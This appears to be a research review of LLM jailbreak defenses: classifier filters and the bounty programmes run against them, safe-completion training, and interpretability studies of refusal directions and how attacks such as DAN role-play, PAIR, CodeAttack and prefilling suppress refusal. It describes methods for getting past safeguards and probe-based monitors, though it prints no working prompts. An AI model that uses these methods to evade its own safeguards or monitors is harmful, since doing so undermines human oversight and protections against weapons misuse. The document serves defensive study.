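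4. Train the classifiers on the results, together with a large amount of harmless text to limit false alarms.

Developers can adapt the filters to a new danger by changing the constitution and generating new examples, without retraining the model that the filters protect.

The output classifier scores the answer after every token, and the system stops the answer if a score passes a threshold. Each score, p, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training penalises every score by −log(p) if the answer turns out harmful and by −log(1 − p) if it doesn't, with an added term for predicting ordinary text. Because the system can't undo a stop, training gradually shifts towards using the highest score so far, so that scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 count as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7.

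Sharma's team tested a prototype with a bounty programme. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. The team offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on nearly every question in a field. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

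The participants spent more than 3,000 hours and sent in 113 reports, none of which showed an attack that got the model to answer all ten questions. One attack seemed to succeed, but it exploited a fault in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. Many of the better reports also scored well because of how they were graded. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that matched many items on the grader's list.

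By a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best participant got answers to six of the ten questions. The researchers argue that partial success is of limited use in work with many steps. In a simplified version of their calculation, someone who needs ten detailed answers and has a 60% chance of getting each would have about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting all ten. This assumes that the chances are independent and that the person can't fill the gaps from other sources.

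The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. The team then built a more practical version that focused on chemical weapons and tested it with automatically generated attacks. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

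Much of the protection came from the input classifier, which is not an outcome-level defense. When the researchers replayed a sample of the bounty attacks, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14%. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier alone might have stopped many of the same attacks, so these figures don't show which filter is better. But the input classifier also blocks requests to answer in code, which the output classifier might not be able to read.

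The public got a chance to attack the system in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary Anthropic updated after the event, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included codes, role-play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words. Anthropic points out that participants had an automatic grader showing when they were succeeding, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and that it left the classifiers unchanged all week.

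### Reading the question and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues found two general weaknesses in these filters, both caused by examining the request and the answer separately. Attackers could scatter a request across a longer, harmless-looking text, so the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model answer in metaphors or code words that looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the request.

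Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This was more robust but used about 50% more compute, so they split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it never refuses an exchange itself.

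The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which reads the protected model's own activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the team estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters. If the probe's score is high enough, the second stage combines it with the score from a separate classifier:

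final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The team tested each design with further bounty programmes. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
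| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

Cost fell sharply, and the final system refuses only about one request in 2,000. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small and the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the programmes. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

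Universal jailbreaks became harder to find. Participants found four that worked on all eight questions against the first system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the last two systems, despite about 1,700 hours of attempts on the final one. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

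The changes that made the filters stronger and reduced the computation they need also made them depend on more than the outcome. The original output classifier used only the answer. The exchange classifier also uses the request, and the probe relies on the model's internal representation of harm. Ball's experiments showed that many jailbreaks make a request register as less harmful in that representation. An attack that also hid the harm from the probe would get through, because the system would never pass the exchange to the second classifier.

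The evidence on the probe is encouraging so far. The probe reads every layer throughout the model's answer, so it has more information than a refusal mechanism that acts when the answer begins. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier bounty attacks, a version of the probe working alone missed about 1.4% of attacks, although the attackers hadn't been trying to fool it. It also wrongly flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did.

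The probe's dependence on activations may even be useful. Its mistakes overlapped less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' mistakes did with each other, and the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. Supporters of several refusal mechanisms want this kind of independence, which here comes from combining two quite different ways of detecting harm.

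### Rewarding safe answers

Circuit breakers and filters interrupt an answer, whereas OpenAI's safe-completion training aims to change what the model writes. Yuan and colleagues developed it for dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. o3 had fully answered the innocent-looking pyrotechnics question, but GPT-5, which received this training, withheld the specific figures, referred the user to safety standards and offered a circuit template without numbers.

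In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose among answering fully, giving only general information, and declining while suggesting something safer. In the reinforcement learning stage, two other models score each answer for helpfulness and safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers a good alternative. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation.

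The formula allows some trade-off between helpfulness and safety, although the stated aim is to be as helpful as possible without breaking the safety policy. An answer that scored 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn 0.7, more than the fully safe explanation. Only minor violations receive such safety scores, so you would expect this training to make failures milder but not necessarily rarer.

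Yuan's team compared the method with refusal training in a controlled experiment, training two versions of a model that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other respects. Another model graded four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT use.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activities became slightly more common, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably minor. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on every kind of request, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but its other improvements over o3 may explain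 part of the difference.

People then judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activities without seeing OpenAI's policy. These are the results, in percent:

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Answers judged more helpful than the paired model's | 30 | 53 | 32 | 56 |

The remaining failures also became less serious. In the controlled experiment, human raters judged a third fewer answers clearly unsafe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. An attack success rate that counts every unsafe answer equally would not show this improvement.

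The prompts came from ordinary use, and nobody tried to adapt attacks to the new training, so the results are good evidence about requests with unclear intent but weak evidence about determined jailbreakers. Safe-completion training works at the outcome level only while the model is learning. After that, no separate system checks the answer, and the model's caution depends on internal mechanisms that a prompt or a change to the weights might disable. Intent also still matters under the policy, since the model should refuse anyone who clearly states a wish to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

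*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that judges safety by the quality of the answer. The paper's own method keeps the model's existing boundary between refusing and complying, and shapes the answer to be more explanatory and constructive.

### Filters as a condition of release

Anthropic now uses filters to control who can have which abilities. On June 9, 2026, it released two versions of the same model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and released Claude Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless material.

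Within days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. It placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access to them for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could do the same things, so the bypass hadn't exposed any of the model's unusual abilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also wrongly flags routine programming more often.

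This episode weakens the claim that an outcome-level defense frees developers from responding to attacks one at a time, because Anthropic still had to repair its filter after a particular bypass. But the repair took about two weeks and didn't require retraining the model. Because the model runs on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, the repair also protected every user at once, which would be impossible for a model whose weights are already public.

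By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until its misuse classifiers improved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as explaining that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) attributes that delay to work on alignment and on protecting the weights from theft.

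The required standard rises with the model's capabilities because a missed answer from a more capable model can do more harm. A filter that misses one attack in a hundred may be good enough when the model adds little to what people can find elsewhere. The same filter could be unacceptable for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic reports can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than nearly all human experts.

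## How to tell whether two routes are different mechanisms

One repair may stop many jailbreaks if they share a mechanism. A defender therefore needs to count the separate repairs required, which may be far fewer than the jailbreaks.

### Two small networks

Let A and B be parts of a model that are either on (1) or off (0), and let an output of 1 stand for unsafe compliance. In what I'll call the parallel network, A and B each act on the output directly:

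output = 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B)

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B) as an example of how a neural network can compute "A or B", where each part is 1 when on and 0 when removed. With both parts on, the output is 1 − max(0, −1) = 1. Removing A gives 1 − max(0, 0), which is still 1. Removing both gives 1 − max(0, 1) = 0.

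In the funnel network, A and B feed a third part, C, and the output copies C:

C = 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B)

output = C

| Part removed | Output of the parallel network | Output of the funnel network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| C | no such part | 0 |

A researcher who removed A and B one at a time would conclude that neither matters in either network. Removing both corrects that mistake but doesn't reveal whether there is a C, which only the funnel network has. In that network, a developer can guard C and ignore A and B. In the parallel network, the developer has to block both A and B or check the output, where the two routes first meet.

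Single ablations can also make a part look more important than it is. If a jailbreak activates A but not B, removing A from the parallel network stops that attack completely. The repair then looks successful, even though a prompt that activates B would still work.

Conmy's team built a tiny transformer that worked like the parallel network and found that none of their three automated search methods identified both inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that solves this problem by starting with the parts disrupted and restoring them one at a time. Restoring either A or B alone brings the output back to 1. But if the output needs both A and B, restoring only one does nothing. Removing either one does stop the output in that case, so a careful researcher tries both kinds of test.

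A simple calculation summarises how two parts combine:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

For A and B in either network above, this score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. It would be 0 if their effects added up, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 if the output needed both. A positive score shows that two parts can substitute for each other, but the researcher still has to look for a part like C.

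Language models can behave like these toy networks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found three connections between components that seemed central to the task. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

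### Parts that compensate for one another

Removing one part of a model can also change what later parts do, even though the model's weights stay fixed while it answers. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this kind of self-repair by removing attention layers, one at a time, from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some MLP layers that normally suppress the most likely answer did so less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost support for the answer.

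Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in several model families when they removed single attention heads. Compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

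Two newer studies disagree about what the compensating parts were doing beforehand. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as dormant backups. In a small version of GPT-2, three attention heads play a large part in choosing the right name. Removing these three heads changed the model's preference for that name over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

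To find backups, Gong's team measured how much more a part matters once the main parts have gone:

growth = effect of removing the part with the main parts gone − effect with them present

In the parallel network, if A is the main part, B scores 1 − 0 = 1, while an irrelevant part scores 0 − 0 = 0. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each part in an intact model isn't always enough to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. In GPT-2, their score ranked a random backup above a random other head 94.1% of the time, versus 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. The advantage disappeared when they first removed three different heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced.

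Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were active all along. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the strength of this main signal and measured the contribution of other components, which mostly followed a straight line:

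contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal. It is 1 normally, 0 when the signal is missing and −1 when the researchers replace it with the signal for the opposite answer. A component with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 normally, so it works against the right answer. It contributes 1 when the signal is missing and 4 when it is replaced. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope γ, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

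A dormant backup might be a second mechanism, but counting a counterweight as one would make the count too high, because its contribution depends on the signal the researcher removed. The dispute is still open, partly because both teams can cite the same task in GPT-2. Ahmad's team could test ten of its heads, and the seven that followed the line were all counterweights. Under either account, a researcher who removes only the main part will underestimate how much it normally does.

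### What to put in place of a missing part

An experimenter who removes part of a model has to put something in its place, and different substitutes can give opposite results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This difference would usually count as good evidence that the chosen neurons were responsible for the answer.

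Yavuz then gave the 12 neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, and the preference hardly changed. The neurons' values were nearly the same for every question. Their usual size was about 2.5, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. The model needed this steady signal to work properly, but there was no sign that the signal carried information about any particular city.

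Ahmad's scale could explain such disagreements. Setting a part to zero, giving it its average value and giving it a value from another prompt are the same kind of intervention at different strengths. Each changes the main signal by a different amount, which depends on the data.

The same problem could mislead someone looking for a refusal mechanism. A component might supply a constant that the model needs for every kind of answer, so zeroing it could disrupt refusal along with everything else. A better experiment would replace the component's values with its values from other requests. Values from requests that the model refuses should leave refusal intact, while values from requests that it answers should weaken refusal if the component helps decide whether to refuse.

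### Different circuits with the same function

Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of a model's components and connections that can perform a task with the rest disabled. If two searches find different circuits, that doesn't necessarily mean the model has two mechanisms.

Chen and colleagues argue that GPT-2 contains many distinct mechanisms for choosing the right name, and that these are active in normal use. They searched the model repeatedly for circuits that could do this task, penalising each search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the resulting circuits both scored 100% but shared only 96 of their 2,351 connections (4.1%). Only 11 connections appeared in all the circuits from 20 searches.

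However, removing one of the two circuits and keeping the rest of the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly the result of guessing between two names. The other circuit was still there, except for the 96 connections the two share. In the parallel network, removing one route leaves the other working. Here, both circuits may need the shared connections, or the rest of the model may interfere with the circuit that remains. Either way, the circuits are not independent in the sense that matters to a defender, because removing one stops the other from working.

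Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits do different things. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a copying task in which a sequence such as A B C D appears, A B C appears again later, and the model has to predict D. They drew the words from five groups, four ranging from rarer to more common and one mixed. Three searches for each group in each model produced 75 circuits.

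Much of the variation between circuits came from the search used to find them. In the largest model, two circuits from the same group shared about 39% of their connections, hardly more than the roughly 37% shared by circuits from different groups. The low overlap between groups therefore doesn't show that the circuits were specialised.

The team then took the connections that appeared in every group's circuits and added those unique to one group. If the unique connections did a special job, they should have helped mainly with words from their own group. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy they added:

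| Model size (parameters) | Gain on the same group | Average gain on other groups | Share that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
| 160 million | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| 410 million | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

The supposedly specialised connections helped with all the groups almost equally. In the models above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The connections common to all five recovered only 14% in the largest model. The groups therefore seem to share a computation that can pass through somewhat different connections.

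Makou's team also swapped internal activations between runs on different groups. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, with no real difference between activations from the same group and those from another.

The researchers checked that their search and transfer tests could detect two mechanisms by building a case with two. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant it should answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing most of the attention heads impaired copying but not memory, while removing most of the MLPs did the reverse. The same tests clearly separated the two rules in all six models. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the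 other, with an average transfer of −6%.

This control makes the main result much more convincing, but the result may not carry over to refusal. The models were small, and changing how common the words are doesn't change the task, so a shared mechanism was likely. Jailbreaks differ from one another far more than prompts that vary only in word frequency. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, but the team didn't study refusal or chat models. They also acknowledge that they haven't ruled out several independent pathways inside the model. Testing for those would require removing several circuits together.

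### How much error to allow

The number of mechanisms can also depend on what a researcher accepts as success. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that could produce walking in a simulated fly. When they allowed an average loss of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, they found only one set of 148 neurons that passed. When they allowed 0.10, other sets of 148 or 149 neurons in the same simulated fly also passed.

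How close a model is to changing its answer matters too. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Copying in the values of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is made the models answer "Simba" instead. Yavuz tested all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons for each question. Across the three models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two combinations that shared no neurons could each change it alone.

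Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs another test. The pattern is plausible because many small changes can switch a model's answer when it is already close to switching. The rat neurons near their tipping point behaved similarly. A model that barely refuses a request might therefore seem to have many independent weaknesses, and stronger refusal training could reduce the number of apparent weaknesses without changing how the model is organised.

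Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, build the tolerance into a measure of degeneracy. Unlike the biological measure, theirs doesn't require a list of every state the system can be in. They find the combined changes to a network's weights that most affect its output, rebuild the trained network from the most important ones, and count how many they need:

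rank = the smallest k for which the network rebuilt from k directions has an error within the tolerance

A network with many weights and a low rank is highly degenerate, since most changes to its weights barely affect what it does. The team trained networks of various widths to imitate a fixed network. Each extra neuron added 21 parameters. It raised the rank by about 10.8 until the network was as wide as the one it imitated, and by only 1.7 after that.

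Matveev's team compared this with pruning, which deletes individual weights or neurons. As the networks got wider, pruning had to keep more parameters to stay within the same tolerance, even when the rank had almost stopped rising. The spare capacity was apparently spread over combinations of many weights, so tests that remove one weight or neuron at a time would miss it. However, the rank isn't a count of mechanisms, and the researchers calculated it only for small networks. On a handwritten-digit recognition task, the rank kept rising with width.

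For refusal, the tolerance is the attack success rate a developer will accept. Suppose a repair aimed at role-play also lowers the success rate of encoded requests from 60% to 15%. If the developer accepts anything below 20%, one repair covers both attacks. If the limit is 5%, encoded requests need a second repair.

### A test for two jailbreaks

Suppose that jailbreak X seems to work through part A of a model and jailbreak Y through part B. The developer first decides what success rate counts as stopping an attack and collects examples of each that work on the unmodified model. Then come three experiments:

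1. **Compare single and joint ablations.** Undo the changes at A, at B and at both, under each attack. Use values from comparable requests as well as zeros.
2. **Swap parts.** Choose a later part, C, where the routes might meet. During a successful run of Y, give C the values it had in a successful run of X on the same request, then repeat with values from a run that ended in refusal.
3. **Try one repair on the other attack.** Repair the model using examples of X only, then measure how often Y succeeds and how many harmless requests the model refuses.

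| Experiment | Evidence for a shared mechanism | Evidence for different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Undoing the change at one part stops both attacks | Each attack depends on its own part and is unaffected by the other |
| Swap | Y still works with values from X but fails with values from a refusal | Y fails with values from X |
| Repair | Both attacks succeed much less often, with little extra over-refusal | Only X succeeds less often |

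If an attack still works when either A or B is ablated alone but fails when both are ablated, A and B can replace each other. The developer should then look for a third substitute, C, before deciding to guard both. The swap needs its second half because replacing the values in a part that does nothing would not affect the attack, wherever the new values came from. The check for over-refusal matters because a repair can make a model more cautious about everything, as Park and colleagues' repair for the tense jailbreak may have done.

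The experiments can give conflicting results. A repair that adds a strong refusal signal late in the model might stop both X and Y even if ablation and swapping indicate that they work differently. The developer would need only one repair for the two mechanisms, but an attacker who learned to suppress the added signal could reopen both routes.

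## How many internal routes to unsafe compliance have been found

Researchers have not yet run this full set of experiments on a broad range of jailbreaks, so there is no direct count of routes. Their totals range from one to more than 2,500 because they have instead counted different things, including directions, features and patterns of failure.

The evidence supports at least two kinds of internal failure under prompt attacks. Either the model fails to recognise that a request is harmful, or it recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. Changes to the weights also cause at least two kinds of damage, which need different repairs. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

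### Directions that control refusal

The difference-in-means formula gives only one refusal direction for each layer and token position. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to look for others. They adjusted a random direction until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones without changing its other answers much.

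They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

Here the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and n is the cone's dimension. A two-dimensional cone is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by ablating 256 directions drawn at random from it. As they added dimensions, more of these directions worked poorly, and the number rose faster in small Qwen models than in large ones.

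A five-dimensional cone doesn't necessarily represent five separate mechanisms, because later layers can mix even perpendicular directions. Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 12), the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both control refusal, and the next layer adds half of the second number to the first. The layer normally outputs (5, 4, 12). If a researcher ablates the second direction before that layer, the activation becomes (3, 0, 12) and the layer leaves it unchanged. Ablating the second direction therefore also reduces later activity along the first, from 5 to 3.

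Wollschläger's team saw this happen in real models, so they proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Directions a and b pass if, at every layer,

cos(x, a) = cos(x′, a) and cos(x, b) = cos(x″, b)

where x is the normal activation, x′ is the activation when b is missing from this layer and all earlier ones, and x″ is the same with a missing. In the example, the cosine with the first direction falls from 0.37 to 0.24, so the pair fails.

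The team penalised such changes during the search and found several directions that were nearly independent of one another and of the difference-in-means direction. Each new direction tended to work less well than the one before, but all worked better than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose as the team ablated more of these directions together, and with four it exceeded the rate for the difference-in-means direction alone. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not produce this gain.

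This is good evidence that more than one signal contributes to refusal in Gemma 2 2B. It doesn't show that the mechanisms are separate, because two independent directions could feed the same later component, as A and B do in the funnel network. The team also optimised every direction for the same target answers, which they acknowledge may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

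A prompt can suppress at least one of the new directions. The team optimised suffixes to do this, and they succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction. But the optimisation also pushed the model to open its reply agreeably, so suppressing the direction may not explain every success.

### Eleven categories of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories concerned safety, such as help with crimes, while others covered questions that lacked essential information, tasks the model couldn't perform, and requests that treated it as a human being. The directions were clearly different. The cosine between two of them was typically 0.4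 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

Adding any of them still had much the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Directions can't differ much when the model refuses nearly everything, but weaker steering produced a similar trade-off. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. For example, one direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, while others made it raise legal or moral concerns.

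Ablation separated the categories better. When the team removed the safety direction, refusals in the safety categories nearly disappeared, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in four other categories. Something else must produce those refusals. Disabling it wouldn't add a route to unsafe compliance, though, because a model that tries to answer a question with missing details will give a poor answer but not usually a dangerous one.

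The researchers also calculated one direction from a mixture of all 11 categories. Ablating it overturned 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma, while most single-category directions overturned less than a quarter. The direction for core safety refusals overturned only 1.8% to 14.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the other test, where safety refusals nearly disappeared. The mixed direction's success is the clearer result and suggests that the categories have much in common.

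Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern using sparse autoencoders, networks that make an activation easier to interpret by rewriting it as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. A small core of features was common to all 11 categories. Many others appeared in only one or a few categories and affected the style or subject of the refusal. The number of directions therefore reflects the number of categories they chose to study, and a twelfth category would probably have given a twelfth direction. For a defender, the shared core matters more than how many directions there are.

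### Recognising harm and acting on it

To refuse a harmful request, a model must at least represent the request as harmful, and that representation must lead to a refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness that differs from the refusal direction. According to the summary of their result in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), harmfulness appears at the tokens of the request and refusal at the tokens that follow it.

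When Zhao and colleagues steered models by adding the harmfulness direction, the models interpreted harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing whether they represented the request as harmful. A model can therefore refuse a request it internally represents as harmless, which is one way over-refusal could arise.

If the recognition stage fails, the model processes a harmful request much as it would a harmless one. The refusal mechanism may be intact, but nothing triggers it, and a monitor that relies on the model's representation of harm will also miss the attack. If the refusal stage fails instead, the model still represents the harm but doesn't refuse. Better recognition wouldn't help, but a monitor could still detect the harm.

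Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, studied the two stages in three models. To isolate the second stage, refusal, they ran each model with its refusal-related attention heads on and off, then compared how much this changed its activations for harmful and harmless requests. The directions for recognition and refusal were nearly opposite in early layers (cosine about −0.9) and almost as unrelated as two random directions in late layers.

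The team then added the recognition direction while the models answered 100 prompts that had both an innocent and a harmful reading. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Harmful readings before | Harmful readings after | Share of the latter that ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 42 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 27 | 74 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 96 | 93.8 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that recognition and refusal are separate in all three models. Llama's results fit this conclusion well, since the model usually wrote something dark or threatening with a warning attached. In Mistral and Qwen, stronger recognition nearly always led to refusal, as it should when safety training works, so the two stages are distinct but closely connected in those models.

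Other experiments show that the second stage can be switched on or off. Adding the refusal direction made Llama refuse 96% of the harmless requests in one collection and 64% in another, while Mistral and Qwen refused only 6% to 42%. Subtracting it led all three models to comply with 76% to 98% of harmful requests. With the refusal heads switched off, strengthening recognition up to twentyfold never produced a refusal, but this result is less informative than it sounds because those heads are the parts that produce refusals.

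### Where different attacks break the chain

Real jailbreaks can interfere with either stage or both. *HARC* (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal signals under three attacks, both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote the answer.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona (DAN) | Intact | Suppressed | Recover strongly |
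| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | Reversed | Active | Recover strongly |
| Request posed as code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Reach a moderate level |

The PAIR result is the strangest, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. He et al. saw something similar in Llama-2-7B, where PAIR left the main refusal head at full strength. A defense that restores the refusal signal should therefore help more against the role-play persona than against PAIR. But each row describes one attack, and other role-play prompts might behave differently.

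Prefilling attacks leave the model's recognition of harm intact. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested prefilling on small models from three families and on one with 14 billion parameters. On prompts where the attack worked, a probe gave harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98, as high as on prompts the model refused. According to the paper, the attack works because a language model tends to continue whatever text it has started, not because the attack suppresses a particular safety mechanism. Restoring the activations from a refusal raised the refusal rate to 74%, while restoring the harmfulness direction helped only partly.

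*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found a similar division among attention heads, mostly in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Attack templates suppressed one group of heads, which was enough to make the attacks succeed, while another group still represented the harm. These results show steps where the process leading to refusal can fail, but several mechanisms could cause failure at the same step. For example, the persona and prefilling both leave recognition of harm intact but may prevent refusal in quite different ways.

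### Predicting whether an attack will succeed

If all jailbreaks worked alike, a classifier trained to recognise some kinds of successful attack should also recognise others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt.

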